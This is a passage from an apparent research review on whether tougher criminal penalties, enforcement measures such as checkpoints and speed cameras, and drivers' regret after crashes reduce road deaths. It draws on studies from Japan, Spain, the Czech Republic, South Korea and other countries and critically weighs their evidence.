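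These estimated falls are large but uncertain. The confidence interval for Santiago runs from 6% to 93%, and the falls are statistically significant only in the most complex of three models, which also allowed Uber's arrival to change the trend. In Concepción the rate then rose quickly enough to cancel the initial fall in about a year. We can also learn very little about deaths from a figure that combines them with injuries, because alcohol-related crashes nationally injure about 30 people for every one they kill.

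The law made prison less certain than its text implies. In a case summarised by Chile's public defender service, the country's Constitutional Court found the rule requiring a year in prison disproportionate. In another case, the prosecutor acknowledged that the court had upheld many such challenges. Each ruling applies only to its own case, so a drunk driver who killed someone still risked prison but might avoid it with a good lawyer.

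### Japan, 2001

In November 1999 a heavily drunk truck driver crashed into a car in Tokyo, and two young children died in the resulting fire. In April 2000 a drunk driver without a licence killed two students in Kanagawa. The families' grief and the light sentences received wide coverage, and by October 2001 about 370,000 people had signed a petition for tougher sentences. In December 2001 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for killing someone through dangerous driving from 5 years to 15. In June 2002 it lowered the alcohol limit from 0.05% to 0.03% and raised fines for drunk driving severalfold.

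Most studies of a law assume that any change begins when the law takes effect. In *Onset of a Declining Trend in Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Drunk-driving*, Nakahara, Katanoda and Ichikawa (2013) used a method that finds turning points without relying on the dates of laws or individual crashes. From police data on fatal crashes between January 1995 and August 2006, they calculated the monthly share in which the driver mainly at fault had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.05%. Using a share removes influences that affect all fatal crashes alike, such as traffic volume and emergency care.

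| At-fault drivers with at least 0.05% alcohol | Month when the share began to fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | February 2000 | March 1998 to June 2001 |
| Car drivers | October 1999 | November 1997 to May 2001 |
| Drivers under 45 | April 2000 | March 1999 to June 2002 |
| Drivers aged 45 and over | January 2002 | April 2000 to September 2002 |

For drivers as a whole, the entire interval lies before the new maximum sentence, so the sentence probably didn't start the decline. Nakahara and colleagues think it started because the publicised crashes turned public opinion against drunk driving. They point out that the tougher law affected only drivers who had killed someone, and hardly anyone expects to do that. Extra policing is an unlikely cause, since police crackdowns after such crashes typically lasted about a week. The number of drivers charged with drunk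 driving fell by 24% in 2000.

Nakahara and colleagues' evidence for publicity is mostly timing, and they didn't measure news coverage. The intervals around their estimated dates are more than three years wide, and the best estimate for car drivers is a month before the Tokyo crash. A second crash makes their explanation more convincing, though. In August 2006 a drunk driver in Fukuoka hit a family's car, which fell into the water, and three children died. An earlier study by Nakahara and Ichikawa found that fatal drunk-driving crashes fell abruptly straight afterwards, a year before Japan raised penalties again.

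The laws may still have caused much of the decline after it began. The share of fatal crashes caused by drivers at or above 0.05% fell from 11.4% in 1999 to 9.9% in 2001 and 7.2% in 2003. About two-thirds of that fall came after 2001, and the new maximum sentence had been in force for only a few weeks by the end of that year. The sentence is most likely to have affected drivers aged 45 and over, because their share began to fall a month after it took effect and had roughly halved by November 2002. Nakahara and colleagues think the June 2002 changes mattered more, and the interval is wide enough to include the start date of either law.

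Nagata, Setoguchi and colleagues (2008), in *Effectiveness of a law to reduce alcohol-impaired driving in Japan*, studied the June 2002 law. After adjusting for the earlier trend, they found an immediate 20% fall in alcohol-related deaths per kilometre driven. The heavier prison sentence had come only six months before, and their model did not separate the effects of the two changes. But the government's publicity concentrated on the new fine. In one advertisement, a bartender hands a bill for $4,250, the fine for the conduct offence of drunk driving, to a drunk customer who plans to drive home.

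Japan's government has since tried to make the heavier charge easier to apply. The law described dangerous speed in vague terms, such as a speed that makes the car difficult to control, and many cases ended in a conviction for negligent driving. On 31 March 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill with numerical limits for speed and alcohol, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts Legislation on Dangerous Driving Numerical Standards*. Killing or injuring someone while driving more than 50 km/h over a 60 km/h limit would always count as dangerous driving. On faster roads the threshold would be 60 km/h over the limit. The Justice Ministry planned for the changes to take effect that summer. They would make a long sentence more likely after a fatal crash without raising a speeding driver's chance of having such a crash.

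### South Korea, 2018 and 2020

South Korea's Yoon Chang-ho Act, named after a person killed by a driver, took effect on 18 December 2018. It raised the minimum sentence for killing someone while driving drunk from one year to three, with a maximum of life imprisonment. In the following year, drunk-driving crashes in Seoul fell from 2,921 to 2,195 and deaths in them fell from 27 to 13, according to police figures in Yoo's *'Yoon Chang-ho Law Effect Evident'* (2021), an Asia Economy article.

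Deaths fell from 27 to 13, more than chance alone would usually produce, but the heavier sentence was not the only change. On 25 June 2019 the government lowered the alcohol level for a licence suspension from 0.05% to 0.03%, and raised penalties for repeat drunk driving even when nobody was hurt. The first year's figures therefore include about six months under both laws. Deaths rose slightly to 16 in the second year, when the pandemic had closed bars and reduced traffic. National figures and a comparison with crashes by sober drivers would better show the effect of the heavier sentence.

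Under the Min-sik Act of March 2020, a driver whose negligence kills a child in a school zone faces three years to life in prison. Children were involved in 483 school-zone crashes in 2020, 514 in 2022 and 486 in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *4 Years Since the Introduction of the 'Minsik Law'* (2024). Two or three children died each year over that period.

These figures are only weak evidence that the harsher penalties failed. Schools were closed for part of 2020, so fewer children walked to them and there were probably unusually few crashes. A flat trend since then could hide an improvement on 2019. The government also increased the number of cameras from 6,336 in 2020 to 15,952 in 2023, and added traffic lights and a 30 km/h limit. If crashes had fallen, it would be impossible to tell whether the cause was fear of prison or fear of a fine. Two or three deaths a year are also too few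 to reveal a modest effect.

### England and Wales, 2022

The higher maximum for causing death by dangerous driving took effect on 28 June 2022, but actual sentences have changed less. The 2023 guideline gives judges starting points of 12, 6 and 3 years for three levels of blame, from highest to lowest, compared with 8, 5 and 3 years in the previous guideline. If the first years of a sentence deter most, as Nagin argues, the reform added time mainly to the longest sentences, where it was likely to have the least effect.

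Road deaths in Great Britain fell 10%, from 1,711 in 2022 to 1,538 in 2025. In the United States, they fell 14% over the same period without a comparable national reform. The British trend before the law is also hard to establish, because lockdowns cut traffic in 2020 and 2021.

The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of success. The reform didn't change what counts as dangerous driving or what prosecutors must prove, so their caseload depends mainly on how many fatal crashes occur and how well the police investigate them. A fall could mean that drivers had become more careful, or only that cases were waiting longer for a trial.

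### What the cases show together

| Law | Change in penalty for killing | Deaths afterwards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2001 | Maximum from 5 to 15 years | Drunk drivers' share of fatal crashes fell from 9.9% in 2001 to 7.2% in 2003 | The fall began earlier; fines rose and the alcohol limit fell in 2002 |
| Chile, 2014 | At least a year in prison for drunk drivers | Estimated 21% fall, but possibly anything from −43% to +8% | Too few deaths |
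| Italy, 2016 | Prison became a real prospect | 11% fall (Bruzzone and colleagues) or no change in deaths per crash (Basili and Belloc) | The studies conflict; the data end in 2016 |
| South Korea, 2018 | Minimum from 1 to 3 years for drunk drivers | From 27 to 13 in Seoul | Alcohol limits fell six months later |
| South Korea, 2020 | At least 3 years for killing a child in a school zone | Two or three a year throughout | More cameras; the pandemic |
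| England and Wales, 2022 | Maximum from 14 years to life | 10% fall in Great Britain by 2025 | No reliable trend before the law |

A large, lasting effect on total deaths now looks unlikely. Italy was a good place to look for one because it had more than 3,000 deaths a year, a sharp rise in the threat of prison and ten years of figures, but those figures show no sign of it. A lasting reduction of 2% or 3% remains possible, because none of these studies could detect one that small. In Italy, that would be 60 to 100 lives a year.

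The more promising results mostly involve alcohol. Drunk-driving crashes fell in Chile, and deaths in Italy fell most at night. This fits the idea that the threat of punishment works best on decisions people make before they set off. Bruzzone and colleagues found no clear fall in injuries in Italy, although the law introduced prison for causing serious injuries. If heavier sentences had made drivers more attentive in general, injuries should have fallen too.

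Publicity is a serious alternative explanation even for the promising results. Japan's experience suggests that a shocking death can change behaviour before the law does, so a before-and-after study may overstate the effect of a tougher penalty by including the public's reaction to the crash. It can also understate the effect if drivers have already become more careful by the time the law takes effect, because the baseline period is then safer than usual.

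None of these countries stopped prosecuting drivers who kill someone, so the studies measure the effect of increasing an existing penalty. They can't show how people would drive if killing someone carried no criminal penalty. Italy before 2016 comes closest, because drivers who killed someone were very unlikely to go to prison, but they still faced a trial, a conviction and a criminal record.

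## Penalties and enforcement aimed at dangerous driving itself

Many governments have made the penalties for speeding and drunk driving more certain, more severe or both. Crashes and deaths have often fallen afterwards, in one country by a third, but much of the improvement has tended to disappear within months.

### Spain, 2007

On 1 December 2007, Spain rewrote the part of its penal code that deals with driving. Exceeding the limit by more than 60 km/h in towns or 80 km/h elsewhere could now bring three to six months in prison or a fine, as well as community service and the loss of a licence for one to four years. The same penalties applied to driving with more than 1.2 g of alcohol per litre of blood (about 0.12%). Speeding and drunk driving were already crimes, but the penalties had been milder and the code had set no threshold, so judges decided case by case.

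Novoa, Pérez and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on road traffic injuries of criminalizing road traffic offences*, tested the reform with an interrupted time series of monthly police counts of drivers in injury crashes. The counts ran from 2000 to 2009 and included 25 months after the reform. Their model adjusted for season, national fuel consumption, a road safety programme that began in 2004 and the licence points system introduced in July 2006.

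| Estimated change after the reform (95% confidence interval) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in injury crashes | −7% (−11 to −3) | −1% (−5 to +3) |
| Drivers seriously injured | −14% (−19 to −7) | −7% (−17 to +4) |
| Drivers killed | −11% (−19 to −3) | −18% (−36 to +5) |

The reform seems to have changed men's driving more than women's, which would make sense if men more often drive drunk or far above the limit. The evidence on deaths is less clear because only about 18 women a month died while driving. The estimate for women is therefore very imprecise and is compatible with a larger fall than men's.

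Among all road users, about 680 fewer men and 100 fewer women died in the 25 months than the model predicted, though the figure for women could be due to chance. That is roughly 370 fewer deaths a year in a country that had 3,100 road deaths in 2008. If the reform caused even half of that reduction, it prevented more deaths than any of the heavier sentences for drivers who kill has clearly prevented.

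But a deep recession began at almost the same time. Fuel consumption dropped suddenly in 2008 and 2009, and people who drive less have fewer crashes. Novoa and colleagues adjusted for fuel and got similar results when they left out 2009, the worse of the two years. But the adjustment assumes that driving fell equally among all groups. If young men lost work and cut their driving more than other people did, the law's estimated effect would include part of that fall. Young men and motorcyclists showed some of the largest improvements.

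The pattern by time of day also raises doubts about the role of alcohol. Men's involvement in crashes fell by 10% on weekend nights, when drunk driving is most common, but by 12% during the day on weekdays. The recession or fear of a speeding charge could explain this better. The four estimates by time of day range from 8% to 13% and average about 11%, although together they cover the same crashes as the overall estimate of 7%. The result evidently varies by several percentage points depending on how the model fits the data.

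Police also caught more people, and prosecutions for traffic crimes rose from 43,296 in 2007 to 87,755 in 2008. A publicity campaign ran in all the news media. Novoa and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new penalties from that of stricter enforcement. Spain's experience is therefore good evidence that punishing conduct can reduce crashes, but it does little to show whether the prison terms mattered.

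Pedestrians gained less than drivers did. The number of male pedestrians injured hardly changed, and men driving cars in towns had about as many injury crashes as before. The improvement in Spain was mainly on roads outside towns, although the threat of punishment should matter most on town streets.

### The Czech Republic, 2006

The Czech reform of 1 July 2006 allows a stronger test because neighbouring countries made no major change to their traffic laws. It introduced penalty points and an automatic one-year licence suspension at 12 points, which a driver could reach with two or three offences. Fines for speeding tripled. Heavily drunk drivers could go to jail, and the police gained the power to take a licence on the spot.

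Montag (2013), in *A Radical Change in Traffic Law*, compared monthly deaths per million cars in regions of the Czech Republic, Austria and the former West Germany from 2004 to 2008. He used *difference-in-differences*, subtracting the change in the other two countries' rates after the July 2006 reform from the change in the Czech rate over the same months. This method works only if the rates would have moved together without the reform, as they had in the 30 months before it.

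| Time since the reform | Estimated change in Czech deaths |
|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | −33% |
| Months 4 to 6 | −10% (not significant) |
| Months 7 to 9 | −13% (not significant) |
| Months 10 to 12 | −7% (not significant) |
| After the first year | 0% (not significant) |

The law saved about 119 lives in its first three months, with a 95% confidence interval from 51 to 204. Deaths in July were less than half the number the comparison predicted. Montag's standard error implies that the effect after the first year was between about 11% fewer deaths and 12% more, so the law may have had a modest lasting benefit but not a large one.

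He also obtained internal police records for 2006 and 2007. The number of officers on traffic enforcement rose slightly, but the hours they worked on it fell by about 24% between the quarter before the reform and the end of 2007. The hours they spent using speed guns fell by about 44%. Officers found more stolen cars and wanted people in the same period, so they may have turned to other work.

The decline in policing may help explain the lack of a lasting effect, but it can't explain the rebound in the autumn, because police hours were already lower in the summer, when deaths fell most, than in the spring. Montag thinks drivers overestimated the new risk after months of political argument and news coverage, then relaxed when they saw how rarely anyone was punished. He had no survey of drivers' beliefs to confirm this, though the timing fits.

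### Guangzhou and Mexico City

On 1 May 2011 China made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level above 0.08%, and offenders also lose their licence for at least five years. In *Evaluating the Impact of Criminalizing Drunk Driving on Road-Traffic Injuries in Guangzhou*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied 54,887 road injuries that the city's ambulance service attended between 2009 and 2012. After adjusting for trend, season, weekday and holidays, they estimated that the injury rate fell by 9.6% after the law. The fall was 13.3% at night and 6.5% by day, which suggests that less drunk driving was part of the cause. Ambulance calls for drunkenness rose by 39% in the same model, so the fall in injuries was not simply due to people drinking less.

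The number of injuries, however, rose from 38.6 a day in 2010 to 41.7 in 2012. The *rate* fell because Zhao and colleagues divided injuries by both population and the number of vehicles, and the number of vehicles grew by a quarter in those two years. Between 2009 and 2010 injuries had risen as fast as vehicles, which gives some reason to think there would have been more injuries without the law. But extra vehicles in a crowded city can also cause traffic jams, which slow cars and make crashes less harmful. Because there is no comparison city, the estimate depends heavily on how many injuries each extra vehicle would have caused.

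Police had rarely tested drivers before the law, so both the penalty and the chance of detection probably rose. Even so, police in Guangzhou sent prosecutors only 586 drunk-driving cases in the first year, about one for every 3,300 vehicles.

Mexico City, by contrast, relaxed its penalties. It had lowered speed limits, raised fines and installed cameras in December 2015, but on 1 January 2019 a new city government abolished most of the camera fines. That June it replaced them with penalty points that led to road safety courses and community service. Cameras had produced 4.3 million fines in 2018. After the change, only about 5% of violations ended in a course or community service.

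*Evaluation of road safety policies and their enforcement in Mexico City, 2015–2019* (Quintero Valverde, Perez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) found that road deaths were falling by 0.4% a week before June 2019 and rising by 2.3% a week afterwards. It concluded that drivers had noticed that offences no longer had consequences.

Their figures support this conclusion only weakly. Fines stopped in January, but the analysis counts January to early June as before the change. The period after it lasts less than seven months, too short for a reliable trend. The city's death rate was also lower in 2019, at 4.1 per 100,000 people, than the 2016 to 2018 average of 6.7. The estimated rise became much smaller when Quintero Valverde and colleagues reclassified deaths whose certificates gave vague causes. Injury crashes in separate insurance records did begin to rise after June, so some real deterioration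 is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Following individual drivers

National reforms change many things at once. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying *specific deterrence*, the effect of a punishment on the later behaviour of the person punished. Simply comparing convicted and unconvicted drivers would be misleading, because people with many convictions tend to drive more and to drive less safely.

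Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans (2003), in *Traffic-law enforcement and risk of death from motor-vehicle crashes*, therefore compared each driver with the same driver a year earlier. They began with 8,975 licensed drivers in Ontario, Canada, who had been in a fatal crash between 1988 and 1998, regardless of whether they survived or were at fault. They looked for traffic convictions in the month before each driver's crash and in the same month of the previous year. If a conviction had no effect on the risk of a fatal crash, about as many drivers should have been convicted in one month as in the other.

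A total of 135 drivers had a conviction in the month before the crash, and 204 had one in the same month a year earlier. Six drivers had convictions in both months and are excluded because they don't help measure the difference. That leaves 129 and 198, a ratio of 0.65. Drivers therefore had a 35% lower risk of a fatal crash in the month after a conviction (95% confidence interval 20% to 45%).

The benefit was much smaller after two months and no longer statistically significant after three or four. Speeding convictions that carried penalty points were associated with a 51% lower risk, but those without points were associated with no reduction. This suggests that drivers became careful because they were closer to losing their licence. Drivers with suspended licences, who had less to lose, showed no benefit from a further conviction.

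A 35% reduction is surprisingly large, since the sample includes drivers who were not at fault and could have done little to avoid the crash. Convictions for administrative errors reduced the risk about as much as convictions for careless driving. Perhaps any contact with the police makes people more careful for a while, or perhaps they drive less, which would still save lives but would not show that they had learned to drive better.

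Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that it takes about 80,000 convictions to prevent one death. Ontario recorded about a million convictions and 1,135 road deaths in 1993, so the effect on convicted drivers would have saved 12 or 13 lives, equal to about 1% of that year's deaths. Any larger benefit from enforcement would have to come from its effect on other drivers, which this study did not measure.

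*Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen, 2015) presents a fair way to compare drivers. In Washington State, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is guilty of driving under the influence. Above 0.15%, the offence is aggravated, and for a first conviction the minimum jail term rises from 24 to 48 hours and the licence suspension from 90 days to a year.

The breath-testing machines measure alcohol to three decimal places, and drivers can't control their drinking precisely enough to choose 0.079% over 0.081%. Drivers just above and just below a threshold should therefore be alike in everything except their punishment. Hansen plotted the share of drivers who faced another breath test, or refused one, within four years against their original alcohol level. He then fitted a line on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the two lines at that point. This is a *regression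 discontinuity* design, like the studies of Italy's driving laws, but it uses an alcohol level instead of a date. There was no such gap in age, sex, race or earlier tests, which supports the assumption that the two groups were alike.

Among drivers who tested just below 0.08%, about 10% were tested again within four years. Crossing that threshold reduced the share by about 2 percentage points, or 17%. Crossing 0.15% reduced it by a further percentage point, or 9%. Crossing 0.08% also reduced the share who later had a crash that led to an alcohol test, by 0.3 percentage points from about 0.8%. Deaths were too rare for Hansen to study.

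The result at 0.15% is unusual evidence that more severe punishment deters. Both groups were guilty and faced the same penalties for a second offence, but those who had received the heavier punishment reoffended less. Some of them may have reoffended less because they couldn't drive. The longer suspension covered an extra 275 days, about 19% of the four-year follow-up, so it could explain the whole 9% fall if it kept even half of these drivers off the road during that time. Hansen thinks deterrence was the main cause but doesn't rule out this kind of incapacitation.

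In Germany, keeping drivers off the road can explain less of the effect of licence suspensions. Drivers who commit a series of speeding offences within 365 days lose their licence for a month, while those whose offences fall just outside the period keep it. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) found that the suspension made drivers 20% less likely to reoffend within a year. A month is only 8% of a year, so most of the reduction must have come after drivers got their licences back.

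### Sobriety checkpoints

At a sobriety checkpoint, police screen drivers without needing a reason to suspect them. Some US states have banned these checkpoints, usually because a state supreme court ruled against them. *Essays In Health Economics & Economics of Crime* (Matsuzawa, 2025) uses these rulings to compare deaths in states with and without bans between 1980 and 2018. The rulings provide a better test than police decisions about where to set up checkpoints, because police tend to choose places where drunk driving is already bad.

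Deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers rose by 12.4% in the first five years after a ban. They remained 10% to 12% higher in the longer run, although some of those estimates are imprecise. Fatal speeding crashes appeared to fall at the same time, perhaps because officers went back on patrol, but the data are too uncertain to confirm this.

Arrests for drunk driving rose by 12% to 17% after the bans on checkpoints, but they should have fallen if checkpoints had worked mainly by catching people. More people also said in surveys that they had driven drunk, at least in the short run. The checkpoints seem to have deterred people from driving after drinking, even though police in the United States make an arrest on fewer than 1% of drunk-driving trips.

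Banerjee and colleagues ran a randomised trial of police checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. Matsuzawa reports that places in the trial where the checkpoint moved around had 17% fewer crashes and 25% fewer deaths than places with none. Randomisation rules out most of the problems that affect comparisons before and after a law. Indian roads and policing differ from those of richer countries, but the American results are in the same direction, and earlier US studies found reductions of between 8% and 70%, depending on the area.

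### Speed cameras

An ordinary speed camera measures a car's speed at one point, so drivers can brake for it and speed up again. The Safety Tutor system on Italy's motorways photographs number plates at two places 10 to 15 km apart and calculates the average speed between them. Drivers whose average exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance receive a fine. Because detection is almost certain, the system is close to an ideal test of how certainty of detection affects driving.

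The operator's evaluation credited Safety Tutor with halving the death rate after a year, but it didn't account for other causes. *On the impact of average speed enforcement systems in reducing highway accidents*, by Borsati, Cascarano and Bazzana, compared 50 stretches of toll motorway between 2001 and 2017. Because the operator may have put cameras on the most dangerous roads first, the study used road ownership to predict which stretches would get them, then tested whether the predicted coverage reduced crashes. Ownership could predict coverage because the company that developed the system installed it mostly on its own network, whose boundaries dated from about 50 years earlier.

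Extending the system to another tenth of a motorway reduced injury crashes by 3.9%. If each tenth had the same effect, covering the whole road would reduce them by about a third, close to the 31% and 32% that earlier studies found on individual Italian motorways.

Borsati and colleagues found no significant effect of the cameras on fatal crashes. This is surprising, because speed usually affects how badly people are hurt even more than it affects whether they crash. They suggest that safer cars, better road surfaces and perhaps better medical care did more to prevent deaths. Fatal crashes are also much rarer than injury crashes, so a real effect would be harder to detect. The study doesn't support the claim that the cameras halved deaths, though they may still have saved some lives.

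In an older pooled analysis cited by Redelmeier and colleagues, automated speed enforcement reduced risk by 19%, while officers with speed guns reduced it by only 2%. Red-light enforcement reduced risk by 11% and drink-driving enforcement by 4%. Cameras may do better than officers because they are always present, but the individual results behind these averages varied widely.

### Heavier penalties alone

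In 1998 New South Wales, Australia, doubled the maximum jail terms, fines and licence disqualifications for nearly all drink-driving offences, and courts then imposed heavier sentences. Drivers already knew they had a fairly high chance of being stopped for a random breath test, so the reform mainly changed the severity of punishment. If harsher penalties deter people only when they are reasonably likely to be caught, New South Wales was a favourable place to try them.

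The heavier drink-driving penalties had no visible benefit. In *Raising the bar* (2004), Briscoe compared crashes per 100,000 vehicles before and after the change and found significant increases in three kinds of non-fatal crash. One was single-vehicle crashes at night, which are the most likely to involve alcohol. The penalties are unlikely to have made people drink and drive more, so something else probably raised crash rates and could have hidden a small deterrent effect.

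Tavares, Mendes and Costa found that higher maximum sentences for traffic violations in Portugal reduced monthly crash and injury rates by an average of only about 0.5%, according to Davis in *Traffic-law enforcement & its relationship with risk of death from crashes*.

The findings from New South Wales and Washington State seem to conflict on whether harsher penalties work, but the studies measured different people. Hansen's drivers had all been punished themselves, while Briscoe's crash figures cover all drivers, many of whom probably never heard that the maximum penalty had doubled. The kind of penalty may matter too. Magistrates in New South Wales varied widely in the fines they gave drunk drivers, and higher fines did not significantly reduce reoffending. In Washington, the largest difference in penalties at the upper threshold was in the length of the suspension.

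Some evidence from American laws in the 1980s also supports licence suspensions. Chaloupka, Saffer and Grossman (1991), in *Alcohol Control Policies and Motor Vehicle Fatalities*, compared 48 states between 1982 and 1988. They estimated that a one-year suspension imposed by the licensing agency after an arrest, without waiting for a court, would reduce road deaths by 9%. Mandatory jail had no detectable effect, but the terms were only one to three days. Zador and colleagues, however, found that mandatory jail or community service did reduce deaths, while Evans and colleagues found no effect from either jail or agency suspensions. If Chaloupka and colleagues are right, agency suspensions work better than mandatory jail because they are more certain and can take effect long before a trial.

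Norway and Sweden stopped requiring jail for drunk drivers above a certain alcohol level, and road deaths did not rise. Novoa and colleagues point out that the researchers who studied the change did not look at alcohol-related injuries separately or adjust for other laws, so the change could have done some harm that the totals don't show.

### Why effects fade

The Czech rebound is an extreme case of a common pattern. Montag reviewed more than a dozen studies of other countries' tougher traffic laws with penalty points. Most found that casualties fell by 20% to 30% at first, but they disagreed about what happened after six months. In Italy, one research group found a lasting effect and three did not; in Ireland, one did and two did not. The estimated effect of Chile's stricter 2012 alcohol limits on drunk-driving crashes also shrank by about two thirds in two years.

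One cause is that drivers learn how likely they are to be punished. When a new law is publicized, people who don't know the likelihood may assume it is high. After some weeks of driving as they used to without meeting the police, they lower their estimate. In the 1980s, the legal scholar H. Laurence Ross similarly concluded from evidence in several countries that laws that made punishment seem more certain worked until the public stopped believing in the enforcement.

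The police may also respond to the law. The political scientist George Tsebelis modelled this as a game in 1989. In a simple version, a driver gains g from speeding and pays a fine F if the police are checking, which they do with probability q. Speeding is worthwhile if g is greater than qF, that is, if q is less than g/F. If the police check more often than that, drivers stop speeding and checking is no longer worthwhile. If they check less often, drivers speed and checking becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium q = g/F, so doubling the fine halves the amount of checking and leaves the amount of speeding unchanged.

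Real police forces don't adjust so neatly, and they have other reasons to patrol. The fall in Czech police hours matches the direction Tsebelis predicted, but two years of records can't show whether the law caused it. A government that raises penalties and then lets the police move to other work may see little improvement.

Even permanent enforcement can lose some of its effect. On the Naples ring road, average-speed cameras reduced crashes by 39% in the first eight months and by 32% over a longer period, and more drivers broke the limit as time passed. Still, most of the benefit lasted. American checkpoints also seem to have kept working for years, since deaths rose after the bans on them.

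Unlike the Czech reform, these measures affect drivers repeatedly. A conviction makes a driver careful for two or three months, so a reminder every few years can't do much. Random breath tests can remind drivers more often, including those who have never broken the law, but only if the police carry out enough of them. *Bust the Boozers* (2023), a report by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, recommends at least 1.1 tests a year for every licence. New South Wales carried out 3.8 million tests in 2022, less than half of what that standard required and 36% fewer than in 2019. The average driver was still tested about once every two years.

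## Whether regret makes drivers safer

Regret might save lives in two ways, neither of which depends on the police. Drivers who have hurt or killed somebody may take more care afterwards, and drivers who have never hurt anybody may take care because they imagine the regret they would feel. This anticipated regret could influence everyone who drives, not only those who have had a crash.

### Agent-regret

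Williams's example of agent-regret is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Hirschfeld-Kroen, Jiang and colleagues (2021) quote his claim that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, "even a spectator next to him in the cab". A passenger can be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver can think "I killed that child". Agent-regret can also lead people to act, for example by offering to compensate the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Susan Wolf sees a "nameless virtue" in taking responsibility for harm in this way, and likens it to generosity because it means giving more than justice requires.

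Guilt involves fault, but philosophers disagree about whether agent-regret does. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz discusses several who think people feel it only if they believe they were, or might have been, at fault. Wojtowicz disagrees, because the lorry driver can be sure he drove safely and still feel worse than a bystander. The dispute matters for safety because a driver who suspects he made a mistake has something to correct, while one who knows he made none can suffer for years without learning anything useful.

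Wojtowicz also points out that a drunk driver can feel guilty just for driving drunk, whereas the careful lorry driver has reason to feel agent-regret only because the child died. As a way of preventing deaths, agent-regret therefore has the same weakness as a result offence, because most bad driving hurts nobody.

### Living with having killed someone

*PTSD, guilt, and shame among reckless drivers* compared 38 men convicted of causing a death by reckless driving with 37 similar men who had not caused one. The convicted men were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder and of guilt about the crash. Both were linked to how severely the court had punished a man, how much responsibility he accepted and whether he thought he could have prevented the crash. Heavy punishment may deepen guilt, but the link may also arise because courts tend to punish worse driving more heavily and men who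 drove worse have more to feel guilty about.

Andreatta, in *Guilt and trauma*, interviewed 25 people who had caused a death or severe injury and found post-traumatic reactions and suicidal thoughts among them. Rassool, in *Experiences of Causing an Accidental Death*, studied five drivers and found that they had struggled to make sense of what had happened and that it had changed how they saw themselves. Neither study can show how common such suffering is. Rassool recruited her participants through an online advertisement, and people who were still troubled were probably more likely to answer it.

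People who suffer more after harming someone do not necessarily change more. *Posttraumatic Growth and Primal World Beliefs* (2022) included 44 people who had accidentally killed or seriously injured someone. They reported modest "post-traumatic growth", meaning positive changes after an ordeal, but those who were more distressed did not report significantly more growth. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate link, and post-traumatic growth does not measure how carefully someone drives.

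### Driving after a fatal crash

Driving records are more direct evidence. *What surviving drivers learn from a fatal road accident* (Rajalin and Summala, 1997) compared the mileage and recorded offences of 245 drivers in the three years before and the three years after they survived a fatal crash. Its control group was 253 drivers chosen at random from the driver register.

About half of the car drivers drove less after the crash, and those with more serious injuries tended to cut down more. But between 27% and 32% of car drivers had an offence on record after the crash, whether or not they had reduced their driving, and convictions tended to rise relative to the distance driven.

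Rajalin and Summala also interviewed 37 of the survivors. All but three said the crash had affected their driving, though only for a fairly short time. Most had become more careful only in the kind of situation that had led to the crash. For example, someone who had hit a pedestrian at a junction might slow down at junctions but still speed on open roads. Rajalin and Summala concluded that car drivers who were not seriously hurt usually returned to their normal driving within a few months.

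After the crash, professional drivers of heavy vehicles had fewer convictions than car drivers. Rajalin and Summala thought that people at work kept reminding the professional drivers to be careful. Professional drivers also have more to lose from a conviction, because a ban can end their careers. If either explanation is right, regret alone was not enough to keep them careful.

These results are good evidence against a large and lasting improvement, but they can't rule out a small or brief one. If a driver committed a third fewer offences for two months, the total over three years would fall by only about 2%. In a sample of 245, chance alone could move a share near 30% by about six percentage points in either direction, and by more in the subset of car drivers. Recorded offences are also a rough measure of danger, since the police never see most bad driving.

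Not every driver who survives a fatal crash did something wrong. In Finland, suicides account for about 12% of fatal crashes, and some of these involve a driver deliberately hitting a heavy vehicle. A lorry driver who survives such a crash may be deeply distressed but has no mistake to learn from.

### Crashes recorded by instruments in the car

Researchers can detect short-lived changes in driving by fitting cars with instruments before anyone crashes. In *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?*, O'Brien, Bible and colleagues used accelerometers and cameras to follow 254 American drivers aged 16 and 17. They counted hard braking, sharp turns and similar manoeuvres per 1,000 miles. During the study, 41 of the teenagers had a severe collision, meaning one that caused significant damage or an injury, set off an airbag or rolled the car over.

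Teenage drivers' rate of harsh manoeuvres dropped by about 34% immediately after a crash, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Drive More Safely in the Months After a Crash*. The rate stayed at that lower level in the second month and rose significantly in the third, but remained below its pre-crash level. It did not change over comparable periods among teenagers who had not crashed.

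Simons-Morton, one of O'Brien's co-authors, has also reported a contrary result. He compared teenagers' risky driving over two days, a week and a month before and after a crash or near-crash, and found no significant change over any of these periods. Near-crashes probably frighten people less than severe collisions do, so including them may have hidden a real effect.

Adults seem to react to crashes too. *Evaluating the Influence of Crashes on Driving Behavior* (2015) used recordings from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which included 51 crashes. It sampled 882 six-second stretches of ordinary driving from the 15 hours before and after crashes. The odds that a driver was also doing something complicated, such as dialling a phone, were 46% lower after a crash (95% confidence interval 7% to 68%).

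The same report counted safety-critical incidents, which are milder than near-crashes and much more common, per hour of driving.

| Change in the rate of safety-critical incidents (95% confidence interval) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| After a first crash | −18% (−31 to −3) | no significant change |
| After a second crash | −53% (−62 to −41) | −57% (−66 to −45) |

*Evaluating the influence of crashes on driving risk using recurrent event models* (Chen and Guo, 2016) reports impressive figures for a second crash, but they describe only the few drivers who had one. Those drivers had evidently not learned enough from the first crash to avoid another.

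### Fear, injury and chance

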